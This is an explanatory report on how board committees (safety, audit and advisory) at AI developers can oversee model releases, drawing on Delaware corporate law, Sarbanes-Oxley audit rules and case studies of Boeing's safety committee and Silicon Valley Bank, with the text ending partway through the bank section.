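# Board Committees at AI Companies: Audit, Advisory and Safety Committees and What They Can Oversee

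## What a board committee is and what powers it can hold

A board committee is a group of directors to which the full board has delegated a defined part of its work and sometimes the power to make decisions. Large companies commonly have one for audit, one for executive pay and one for nominating new directors, and several AI developers now have one for safety. A safety committee may be the last body to look at a powerful AI model before the public can use it. Whether its members can act on what they learn depends partly on corporate law but much more on documents the company writes for itself.

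### What a board does and why it delegates

Shareholders elect a company's directors. The directors hire the chief executive, set the broad strategy and oversee the people who run the business day to day. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, says in its principles of corporate governance that a board's key functions include deciding how much and what kinds of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals, and overseeing the system for managing that risk. Companies in some countries split this work between a supervisory board and a management board. American companies have a single board, which often includes executives as well as outside directors.

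Most of those outside directors have other jobs. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, pointed out that they work part-time and depend heavily on what they are told by the executives they have to oversee. A committee eases this problem somewhat, because three or four directors can meet more often than a full board, read a technical report properly and question staff without the chief executive in the room. The OECD observes that some companies have created a risk committee for this purpose or widened the job of the audit committee. The audit committee's core duties at listed companies come from US federal law.

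### What Delaware law allows

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, even if they operate from another state, so its corporate statute is the natural place to look for what a committee may do. Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the corporation's business or directs its management, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation (the founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. Section 141(c) lets the board delegate that authority to committees. In corporations formed since July 1, 1996, a committee can consist of a single director and "may exercise all the powers and authority of the board" within the limits set by a board resolution or the bylaws.

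A committee cannot approve, or recommend to shareholders, any step on which the statute requires a shareholder vote, except the election or removal of directors. This rules out most mergers, a sale of substantially all the company's assets, dissolution, and most changes to the certificate of incorporation. A committee also cannot adopt, amend or repeal bylaws. Neither limit covers the release of an AI model, so a Delaware board could give a committee final authority over releases by a simple resolution. If a safety committee lacks that authority, the company has chosen not to grant it.

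The members of a board committee must be directors. In a 2016 Delaware case, a company had appointed a former judge, who was not on its board, as the only member of a committee that would decide what to do about a lawsuit. The company was a limited liability company that had copied a corporation's governance rules. The court held that by doing so it had accepted the corporate principle that only directors can serve on such a committee, according to *Obeid v. Hogan*, a note on the case by the law firm Potter Anderson. By the same logic, an outside scientist can advise a safety committee but must become a director to cast a vote that carries the board's authority.

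Directors who delegate a task remain responsible for it. Under the Texas statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Committees of Board of Directors*, delegation does not relieve the board or any director of duties that the law imposes. In Delaware, however, section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on a committee's report.

A board can usually take back power it has given to a committee. The full board can overrule its executive committee, according to *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, a guide from Harvard Business Services, a firm that forms companies. How secure a committee's power is therefore depends on where the company has written it down. Directors can remove a power granted by resolution at any time by passing another resolution, but a power in the certificate is much harder to remove because shareholders normally have to vote on the change.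 The certificate can also give particular directors more than one vote, and under section 141(d) the extra votes count in committee too, unless the company's documents provide otherwise.

The Delaware statute provides one model of a committee with a veto. When a controlling shareholder does a deal with the company, section 144(b) shields the people involved from certain lawsuits if a committee of at least two directors has approved the deal in good faith, by a majority of its disinterested members. The board must have expressly given the committee the power to negotiate and reject the deal, so a committee that can only comment does not qualify. The statute has no equivalent for safety decisions.

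A shareholder can also hold, by contract, a veto that the board cannot withdraw on its own. In 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster, of Delaware's Court of Chancery, struck down parts of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, ruling that they took away powers that section 141(a) gives the board. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2026 because the challenge had come too late. The Supreme Court did not decide whether those parts violated section 141(a), but that question has since lost much of its importance. According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, a newer provision, section 122(18), permits such agreements if the same terms would be lawful in the company's certificate of incorporation.

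### Board, management and advisory committees

A company can call almost any group a "safety committee", so the name is a poor guide to the group's powers. A board committee consists of directors whom the board appoints from among its own members. It answers to the board, and management must follow any decision within its delegated powers. A management committee consists of executives or staff whom the chief executive appoints and who answer to the chief executive. More junior staff follow its decisions because of the chief executive's authority, and the chief executive can reverse those decisions or dissolve the committee.

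An advisory committee usually consists of outsiders chosen by the board or management, and the company is free to ignore their recommendations. For nonprofits, the D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* provides that an advisory committee is not a committee of the board, that its members need not be directors, and that it may not exercise any of the board's powers. The difference also affects directors' legal position. Nonprofit Law Blog's *California* explains that under the state's nonprofit law, a director may rely on the work of a board committee on which she does not serve. To rely on any other committee, she must be able to justify relying on its individual members, such as trusted employees or qualified professionals.

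Advice can influence a company even when it isn't legally binding. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) noted that board members can publish their views or resign in protest, and that employees may take up the cause. They also wrote that a company can make an outside body's decisions binding by setting it up as a separate legal entity and signing a contract with it. At the time, they knew of only one ethics board with such power, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the removal of posts from Facebook and Instagram. Even under that arrangement, a company that defied a ruling would at most be legally liable for breach of contract.

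### A scale of powers

Four degrees of power separate a body that merely hears about a decision from one that can stop it.

| Power | What the body can do | What happens if the body does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Receive reports and ask questions | The decision goes ahead |
| To recommend | Give an opinion, which the decision-maker may reject | The decision goes ahead |
| To approve | Accept or refuse the decisions that the rules send to it | The decision waits |
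| To delay or block | Halt, on its own initiative, a decision that someone else has made or is about to make | The decision goes ahead |

A power to approve releases and a power to block them may have the same effect in a dispute, but they differ when a committee is busy or divided. If a release needs approval, it is held up until members agree, whereas blocking it requires a majority, perhaps within days. However, a power of approval covers only listed decisions. If a committee must approve "major new models", management can avoid review of an upgrade by classifying it as minor. A committee that can block releases on its own initiative could still stop that upgrade.

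A committee's power also depends on who can override it. If the chief executive can lift a block the next morning, the committee can only cause a short delay.

AI developers' own documents often leave this vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on which AI capabilities the companies treat as dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and the reviewers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. The median score on risk governance was 20 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75 percent. The scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may do better or worse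 in practice.

### What the powers depend on

A committee charter sets out the committee's duties, powers, membership and access to information. The OECD treats publishing it as good practice, and without it an outsider can hardly tell how much power a committee has. Procedural clauses can determine whether a committee is able to act. Schuett and colleagues warned that too high a quorum or voting threshold biases a body toward inaction, and that a group which can meet only at the company's request will be useless in an emergency. Delaware's default quorum for a board committee is a majority of its members, and the company can lower that to a third.

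The law or stock exchange rules define an independent director as one who has no job at the company and no material tie to it. These tests detect salaries and business dealings but are poor at detecting friendship or gratitude, and a director who passes them may still own shares whose value depends on the next launch. A director can also be independent of management but owe the seat to a dominant shareholder. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove any director without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders need a cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. If a separate class of shares elects certain directors, only that class can vote to remove them without cause.

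The chief executive has no such power over directors. But a seat on a committee is less secure than a seat on the board. Texas law, for example, expressly lets a board remove a committee member when it judges that to be in the corporation's best interests. For ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues proposed that removal should require a special majority and a special reason, and that no member should be removed for the substance of a decision.

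A company can withhold findings from a committee, deliver them late or bury them in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. Members need enough expertise to notice, so at least one member of an AI safety committee must be able to read a test report critically. They also need their own staff, direct access to the people who ran the tests, and money to hire outside experts. A company that renews a committee's budget each year has leverage over it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for internal audit, a unit that tests controls and reports to the board, mainly because it is difficult to get an accurate view of risk.

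### The three lines model, board observers and public benefit corporations

The three lines model is a common way of dividing this work inside a company. Its chief promoter is the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. Operating teams form the first line and own the risks they create. Specialist teams, such as risk management and compliance, form the second line, which supports and monitors the first. Internal audit, the third line, checks the other two and gives the board assurance, an evidence-backed statement about whether controls work. According to the IIA's paper on the model, second-line staff who take part in management's decisions are "never fully independent from management", even if they report directly to the board. This caution applies to many AI safety teams. The IIA issued a new version on July 8, 2026, as one of its *Statements of Position*.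 *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the new version keeps the core structure.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that several layers of oversight can leave nobody in charge, and that second-line staff may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

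A board observer may attend board meetings and read board papers but cannot vote. Investors often obtain this right by contract. It keeps them informed, and they may be able to persuade the directors.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations. This status gives directors firmer legal ground for giving up revenue for safety, but it does not require a safety committee or give any committee a veto.

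### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards if the model enables novices to complete more than 40 percent of the steps in a laboratory exercise used as a proxy for making a dangerous pathogen. The test result is 37 percent, with a margin of error of plus or minus five points. The safeguards would take six weeks to build.

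The safety team ran the test and knows how uncertain the result is. If the team can block a release, it can hold the model back while it repeats the test with more participants. If it can only advise, it writes a memo recommending delay, and the head of product may read it and release the model anyway. The memo can then change the decision only if it reaches someone with more authority.

The management committee, made up of the heads of research, product, security and legal affairs, considers the matter next. If it has the power to decide, it might choose a limited release with close monitoring, which its members' staff would have to carry out. If it only advises, the chief executive decides alone, and the record may never show that members disagreed. The difference is smaller here than it looks, because the chief executive can reverse this committee's decisions anyway. The evidence changes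 more, since management reduces the eight pages of evidence to one line, "Below threshold", on a slide in its paper for the directors.

Suppose four directors on a board's safety committee receive a slide on Tuesday about a release planned for Thursday. If the release needs their approval, they can ask for the original memo, question its author and insist on a second test, and the launch can't go ahead unless they vote for it. If they can only make recommendations, they can ask the same questions, but the launch date stands while they wait for answers. They can take their doubts to the chief executive and the full board, one of whom would have to act within two days to stop Thursday's launch. A committee with only a right to be informed might not see the slide until the following month.

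The full board, by contrast, has ultimate authority by default under section 141(a). It can delay a release and dismiss a chief executive who resists. But it can only advise if the certificate or a shareholder agreement gives the decision to someone else. It is in much the same position, even with its legal powers intact, if no rule requires releases to come before the directors in time to act. The directors can still replace the chief executive afterward, but they cannot recall a model whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

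## The audit committee: what US law created it to do

The audit committee oversees a company's financial reporting, its outside auditor and, often, risk and compliance. Federal law regulates it more than any other board committee. With a few exceptions, companies listed on a US stock exchange must have one. Federal rules also determine who may serve on it, whom it may hire and who pays. An AI developer decides these matters for itself when it sets up a safety committee.

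### Enron, WorldCom and the Act of 2002

Audit committees existed long before the current rules. The New York Stock Exchange was already revising its requirements for them in 1999, according to *Amending Audit Committee Requirements of Listed Companies*, a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

Enron, an energy trading company, had an audit committee when it collapsed in December 2001. The company had hidden debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. The committee had expertise, since its chair was an accounting professor who had been dean of Stanford's business school. But a Senate subcommittee that investigated the board found that Enron was paying another committee member $6,000 a month as a consultant. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other services, which gave the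 firm a strong reason to keep Enron's executives happy.

WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Its internal auditors had found the entries and reported them to the chair of the audit committee. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* the following month. Murphy (2022) describes the Act as a response to the two scandals, while FindLaw's *Corporate Governance Redefined* attributes it more broadly to increasingly frequent bankruptcies and restatements (corrections to published accounts).

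Section 301 of the Act covers the audit committee's membership and powers, and section 407 covers financial expertise. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* explains that the Act directed the SEC to make the stock exchanges refuse to list any company that does not comply with section 301. The SEC did so in 2003 with Rule 10A-3 (eCFR, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*). A company must tell its exchange promptly once an executive officer learns of a material breach, and it then has a chance to fix the breach before it loses its listing. A private AI developer with no listed securities has none of these duties.

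### Who may serve

Rule 10A-3 requires every member of the committee to be a director and to pass two tests of independence. First, members may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company beyond their pay as directors, although fixed retirement pay for past work is allowed. This ban also covers fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or investment bank in which the member is a partner. Second, members may not be affiliates of the company, which include anyone who controls it and the executives of a controlling company. A shareholder who has no more than 10 percent of the votes and is not an executive officer does not count as controlling the company.

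The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq have added their own conditions, which Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026) compares. Both require at least three members, who must also meet the exchange's general definition of an independent director. That definition excludes anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years or has received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, not counting directors' fees. A director who earns $50,000 a year consulting for the company might therefore count as independent on the full board but could not join the audit committee. Nasdaq also excludes from the committee anyone who helped prepare the company's financial statements in the past three years. A similar rule for a safety committee would exclude people who had recently built or tested the company's models.

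Neither exchange disqualifies a director from being independent just for holding a large stake. The NYSE explains that its concern is independence from management. That makes sense for an audit committee, because false accounts harm shareholders. It is less reassuring for safety, where the people at risk may own no shares and a delay that protects them may cost shareholders money.

A newly listed company has a year to make its audit committee fully independent. It needs one independent member when it lists and a majority within 90 days. An AI developer could therefore release several models as a public company before its committee is fully independent.

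Under Section 407, a company must state in its annual report whether its audit committee includes at least one "audit committee financial expert" and, if not, why. According to Weil, such a person understands accounting principles, internal controls and what audit committees do, and has prepared, audited or analyzed accounts as complex as the company's own, or supervised people who do. A person can gain this knowledge by working as an accountant or finance chief, or through "other relevant experience" that the company's board judges sufficient.

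The exchanges require more than disclosure. Every member must be able to read a balance sheet, although the NYSE allows new members a reasonable time to learn. At least one member must have a stronger background in accounting or finance. Nasdaq accepts a former chief executive who had responsibility for financial oversight, so that member does not have to be an accountant.

### Control over the auditor

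The committee's strongest power is over the outside auditor, the accounting firm that examines the company's financial statements. Rule 10A-3 makes the committee "directly responsible" for appointing the firm, setting its pay, deciding whether to keep it and overseeing its work. Executives therefore cannot replace the firm with a more agreeable one on their own. The firm reports directly to the committee. If the auditor and the finance chief disagree about when to record revenue from a large contract, the committee resolves the dispute. Shareholders may still vote on the choice of auditor, but any recommendation to them must come from the committee.

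The committee also needs information that managers might prefer to keep from it. Rule 10A-3 requires it to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Because the requirement covers only those subjects, it gives an engineer who thinks a colleague has concealed a failed safety test no right to take the matter to the audit committee, though a company can choose to extend the procedures to such complaints.

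Under the same rule, the committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers as it "determines necessary to carry out its duties". The company must pay them and the auditor whatever amounts the committee decides, so management cannot discourage an investigation by refusing to fund it.

NYSE rules also require the committee to meet with management and the outside auditor to discuss the annual and quarterly accounts. The chair cannot poll members individually instead. The committee must also meet separately, from time to time, with each of management, the outside auditor and the internal auditors. In its private session, the outside auditor can tell the directors things the finance chief would not want to hear. The committee must ask about any limits on the auditor's work, any refusal of information and any significant disagreement with management. It must also review its own performance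 every year and publish its charter on the company's website.

The NYSE, unlike Nasdaq, requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Newly listed companies have a year to set one up.

### The duty to discuss risk policy

An NYSE-listed company's audit committee must also "discuss policies with respect to risk assessment and risk management". Under the exchange's commentary, the chief executive and senior managers assess and manage risk, while the committee discusses the guidelines for doing so and the company's major financial risks. Another body may oversee particular risks, and the audit committee then reviews that body's processes "in a general manner".

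Lawyers have complained that this is hard to apply. WilmerHale's *Bar group asks NYSE to revise risk oversight rule* called the commentary "somewhat ambiguous" because it seems to give the committee general oversight of risk management while allowing companies to handle risk outside the committee. For an AI developer, the duty probably includes discussing how the company decides whether a model is dangerous. It does not require the committee to review any particular model, and it gives the committee no power to stop a release.

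The committee must also help the board oversee compliance with legal and regulatory requirements, a duty that may matter more as AI law develops. The NYSE does not limit this duty to financial law, so it already covers compliance with any statute that requires a developer to publish a safety framework or report incidents. The company cannot give this duty, or the one on risk policy, to a different committee, because the NYSE makes the listed audit functions the "sole responsibility" of the audit committee. A new safety committee would therefore have to work alongside the audit committee.

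### What a controlled company escapes

A company is "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. The NYSE does not require controlled companies to have a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and director nominations. Nasdaq has similar exemptions. Meta qualifies because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes.

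According to CFO magazine, the NYSE held that whoever has voting control is generally entitled to decide who sits on the board. Beth Young, then at the research firm The Corporate Library, replied that controlled companies may need outside influence the most.

The audit committee rules apply even to controlled companies. They come from an act of Congress and Rule 10A-3, which has no exemption for controlled companies, and an exchange cannot waive a federal requirement. The ban on affiliates keeps the controlling shareholder, and any executive of a controlling company, off the committee. A director who sits on the boards of both a parent company and its listed subsidiary may serve if the director has no other ties to them and receives only ordinary directors' pay.

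These protections are limited because the controlling shareholder still elects the committee's members. The law bars paid consultants from the committee, but it does little to stop the shareholder from electing a loyal friend.

### Evidence that audit committees make a difference

Much of the useful research compares companies from before the Act, when their audit committees still differed in independence. *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002) uses almost 700 yearly observations of large US companies from 1992 and 1993. Earnings management means using accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are. It usually relies on accruals, which are entries for income or costs recorded before the cash changes hands. Accruals often require estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and managers can skew these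 estimates. Klein used a statistical model to predict each company's normal level of accruals and treated the difference between actual and predicted accruals as a sign of manipulation.

These abnormal accruals tended to be smaller at companies where a majority of the audit committee was independent. They rose sharply at companies that had reduced the committee's independence. Yet Klein found no significant benefit from a fully independent committee, which Congress required that same year.

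Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, reached a more favorable result with a different design, matching each of 88 companies that had restated their annual results between 1991 and 1999 with a similar company that had not. Restatements were less common among companies with fully independent committees that met at least four times a year, and among those with a financial expert on the committee. In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) reported that when 702 new directors joined audit committees, share prices rose on average for experts in accounting, but not for people whose financial experience came from other work, such as running a company.

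*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) reviewed the early studies and concluded that they did not support making full independence compulsory. The case for a mostly independent committee with expertise is stronger, though still far from proven. All these studies measure associations, and honest managers may both appoint independent directors and keep accurate accounts. Better evidence is hard to get because almost every listed US company has had to meet the same standard since 2004, which leaves researchers few companies for comparison.

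### Could an audit committee oversee AI safety?

Boards have been moving AI oversight to the audit committee. The accounting firm EY reviewed the filings of 80 Fortune 100 companies in 2025. Forty percent had given AI oversight to at least one board committee, up from 11 percent a year earlier, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI oversight disclosures triple as boards elevate technology governance*. The audit committee was the most common choice. Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, put its share at 21 percent.

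*US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the 2025 filings of S&P 100 companies. Of these companies, 54 percent disclosed that the board oversaw AI, and 63 percent of those, or about a third of the whole group, named a specific committee, most often audit or technology. Both reviews count what companies chose to disclose, so part of the increase may reflect fuller reporting. Most of these companies buy AI rather than build it, and their directors may worry more about privacy or accounting errors than about a model that could help someone make a weapon.

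A board has good reasons to assign AI safety to its existing audit committee. The law requires the committee's members to be independent of management, and they already meet on a fixed schedule and are used to questioning staff in private. The committee's right to hire advisers may matter even more. Rule 10A-3 ties that right to the committee's "duties" without limiting it to accounting. If a board adds AI safety to those duties, the natural reading is that the committee can hire outside experts to test a model at the company's expense. A new safety committee would have that right only if the board granted it.

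The committee would lack a settled standard. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with generally accepted accounting principles, a detailed set of rules that companies share. AI developers largely write their own safety frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues found are often vague. Governments have begun to set common expectations. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) advised boards to oversee AI more actively in light of a new White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord is too recent to have a long record of practice. An audit committee could check whether a developer had followed its own framework much more easily than it could decide whether the framework was good enough.

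The committee would also have no equivalent of the outside auditor's opinion, a signed statement on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. A listed company needs that opinion for its annual report, so an auditor who refuses to sign can cause a crisis within days. This gives the audit committee much of its influence, because the committee chooses the audit firm and protects it from management. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also set up a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect audit firms. Outside groups do test AI models, but their favorable reports lack the same legal standing and have no standard form. Accountants have so far offered boards more modest help. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents US audit firms, recommended to audit committees a guide that suggests questions to ask about a company's use of AI.

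Few committee members could fill these gaps themselves. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, a 2026 survey with nearly 250 responses from committee chairs and members, found that 82 percent described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited. Seventy percent named technology, including AI, as the skill their committee most needed. Recruitment may be slow to change this. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors, 81 percent rated fit with the board's culture as very important in a new member, while only 27 percent said the same of specialized expertise in fields such as AI. A disclosure rule like section 407 could put some pressure on boards by making them admit when nobody on the committee can interpret a safety test.

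Audit committees are also short of time. Morrison's *Audit Committee Oversight* (2025) reports that by 2025, 64 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed that their audit committee oversaw cybersecurity risk, up from 39 percent in an earlier year. Tapestry Networks' *Staying ahead of the curve* (2026), which draws on discussions among committee members in North America and Europe, warns that audit committees that do not adapt to their growing agendas risk "becoming reactive rather than strategic". Their calendar is also a poor match for AI releases. The committee can plan its year around the known dates when accounts close, but a developer may want to release a model within days of testing it.

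Splitting the work between committees would avoid some of these problems. CPAB's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026), from Canada's audit regulator, reports that AI oversight often spans several board committees and that companies need to define the audit committee's part, such as risks to financial reporting, internal controls and fraud. At an AI developer, that part could also include checking that staff ran the tests the safety framework requires and that nobody changed a danger threshold after seeing the result. Audit committee members know how to check records and controls of this kind. A separate committee of directors with technical knowledge, able to meet at short notice, would be better placed to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

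## Boeing, Silicon Valley Bank and hospital boards: committees in other high-risk industries

Boeing created a board committee for aircraft safety in 2019, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. Large US banks must have a board committee for risk, and many hospitals have one for quality of care. These are among the closest models for a safety committee at an AI developer, and their records are mixed.

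### Boeing's board before and during the crashes

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide.

Boeing shareholders brought a derivative lawsuit against the company's directors, which means they sued on the company's behalf and any damages would go to the company. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claim. A court at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Zurn's opinion does not establish what happened. But many of the allegations came from Boeing's own minutes and emails, which the shareholders had obtained through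 their legal right to inspect company records.

According to the opinion, no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but did not regularly review aircraft safety, and the full board set aside no regular time for it either. Managers raised the subject when they chose to, and there was no process for bringing employees' safety complaints to the directors.

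The directors did little more after the first crash. They held their first call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. They accepted the chief executive's assurance that the aircraft was safe and, in Zurn's account, treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to put off any investigation of their own.

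A safety committee might well have missed the software flaw before the first crash, since it lay deep in the design. But in the months between the crashes, a committee whose only job was safety would have found it much harder to leave the problem to management.

### The oversight duty and why most lawsuits fail

The shareholders relied on the oversight duty, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. It is often called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the current test in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, and so never learned of problems that needed their attention. Either way,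 shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

The Delaware Supreme Court applied this test to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a case about Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream makers. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019) recounts that a listeria outbreak in the company's ice cream killed three people in 2015 and that the recall of all its products nearly bankrupted it. Managers had food safety procedures, and government inspectors visited the plants, but the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must report problems to it. The court unanimously revived the lawsuit, which a lower court had dismissed. It held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, so the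 directors had to try to monitor it themselves.

Zurn reasoned that aircraft safety was just as central to Boeing. Reports that mentioned safety only when management saw fit did not amount to a system of board oversight. The shareholders had also alleged enough to suggest that the directors ignored the warning of the first crash. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) placed the decision in a series of recent cases in which Delaware judges found, after a product-safety disaster, that independent directors might be personally liable.

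Such outcomes are still unusual. The judge in the original case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Showing that directors were careless is not enough, partly because most large Delaware companies have a clause in their certificate of incorporation that shields directors from damages for carelessness. The claim also belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. To sue without the board's approval, shareholders must show that at least half of its members could not judge the matter impartially, for example because they face a substantial risk of liability themselves. Shareholders must support this with specific facts before they can question witnesses.

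A 2022 case about the software company SolarWinds shows how little a board may need to do to escape liability. Hackers had used the company's software to break into the systems of its customers, including US government agencies. The board had assigned oversight of cybersecurity to two committees. One had received a cybersecurity briefing, but neither reported to the full board on the subject in the nearly two years before the attack came to light. The Court of Chancery thought this was poor oversight but dismissed the lawsuit because weak reporting did not prove bad faith.

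Creating a committee therefore protects directors even if the committee does little. Once a board has a safety committee with a charter and minutes, shareholders can hardly argue that it had no oversight system. Directors face more legal risk if the committee receives bad news and they do nothing. In a 2019 case about the drug company Clovis Oncology, the court let a claim proceed against directors who had allegedly seen signs that managers were overstating a drug's trial results. The law thus gives boards a strong reason to set up a safety committee but less reason to make sure it learns about problems.

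### The settlement and the new committee

Boeing's directors agreed to settle in November 2021. One of the plaintiffs, the Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado, announced the terms in *The Fire Police Pension Association of Colorado and New York State Comptroller* (2021). Boeing would recover $237.5 million from the directors' insurers rather than from the directors themselves, and it had to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, from Lieff Cabraser, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, adds that Boeing agreed to write the separation of chair and chief executive into its bylaws and to have an ombudsperson hear employees' safety concerns for five years.

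By then the board had changed how it oversaw safety. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which Congress had ordered from the US aviation regulator, describes the changes. From April to August 2019, a temporary board committee examined how Boeing designed and developed airplanes. The board then created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing set up a product safety organization whose leader reported to both the chief engineer and the committee, and it moved all its engineers into a single chain of command under the chief engineer. The directors who set executive pay had to consult the new committee about executives' safety performance.

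Boeing's current *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires at least three members, all independent directors, with relevant technical knowledge "to the extent possible". The chief engineer and chief aerospace safety officer must ensure that every meeting covers significant safety events since the last one. They and several other officials can speak to the committee in private session. The committee can consult any employee and hire outside experts at Boeing's expense. Twice a year, it and engineering leaders review the FAA's safety orders for Boeing airplanes.

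These rights give the committee strong access to information, but it has little power over decisions. It reviews Boeing's safety systems and makes recommendations to the board. The charter does not give it the power to stop a production line or hold back a delivery, and the board can remove its members at any time. It meets alongside regular board meetings, and its chair can call additional ones. Some of its duties are mainly about procedure. For example, it must review the process for handling submissions to the "Speak Up" portal, where employees report concerns, but the charter does not require it to read the submissions.

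### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers there opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets but did not file the required record. Other workers closed it the next day without the four bolts that hold it in place. Because there was no record, nobody inspected the work. NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) also describes Boeing's safety management system, its company-wide process for finding and reducing hazards,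 as inadequate in the two years before the accident.

Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee had existed for more than four years when the accident happened. The *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) already covered manufacturing and production, so the accident fell within the committee's remit. Directors could not reasonably be expected to notice four missing bolts, and a report based on the factory's removal records would not have revealed them, because no record of this removal existed. But workers had failed to follow the process for removing parts before. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* describes the problems with that process as "repetitive and systemic" and faults the FAA for not making Boeing fix them. A safety committee is well suited to asking why a known problem keeps recurring. The NTSB's findings do not establish whether anyone told the committee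 about this one.

The FAA's expert panel finished its work weeks after the accident, having conducted more than 250 interviews and studied seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It observed a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture and found that employees at all levels knew little about the company's safety measures. Boeing counted how many people had completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

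Safety also had little weight in executives' bonuses. In 2022 product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual award, even though the safety committee advised on the measures for it.

The committee may still have helped. Boeing might have had more accidents without it, and one failure is weak evidence about the overall rate. But the case shows that a company can give a safety committee independent members, its own experts and private access to safety officials, and still have serious problems that its reporting systems fail to fix. The FAA had much more direct power than the committee. It grounded similar aircraft within a day of the accident, and later that month it barred Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production.

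### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and had put much of their money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10.

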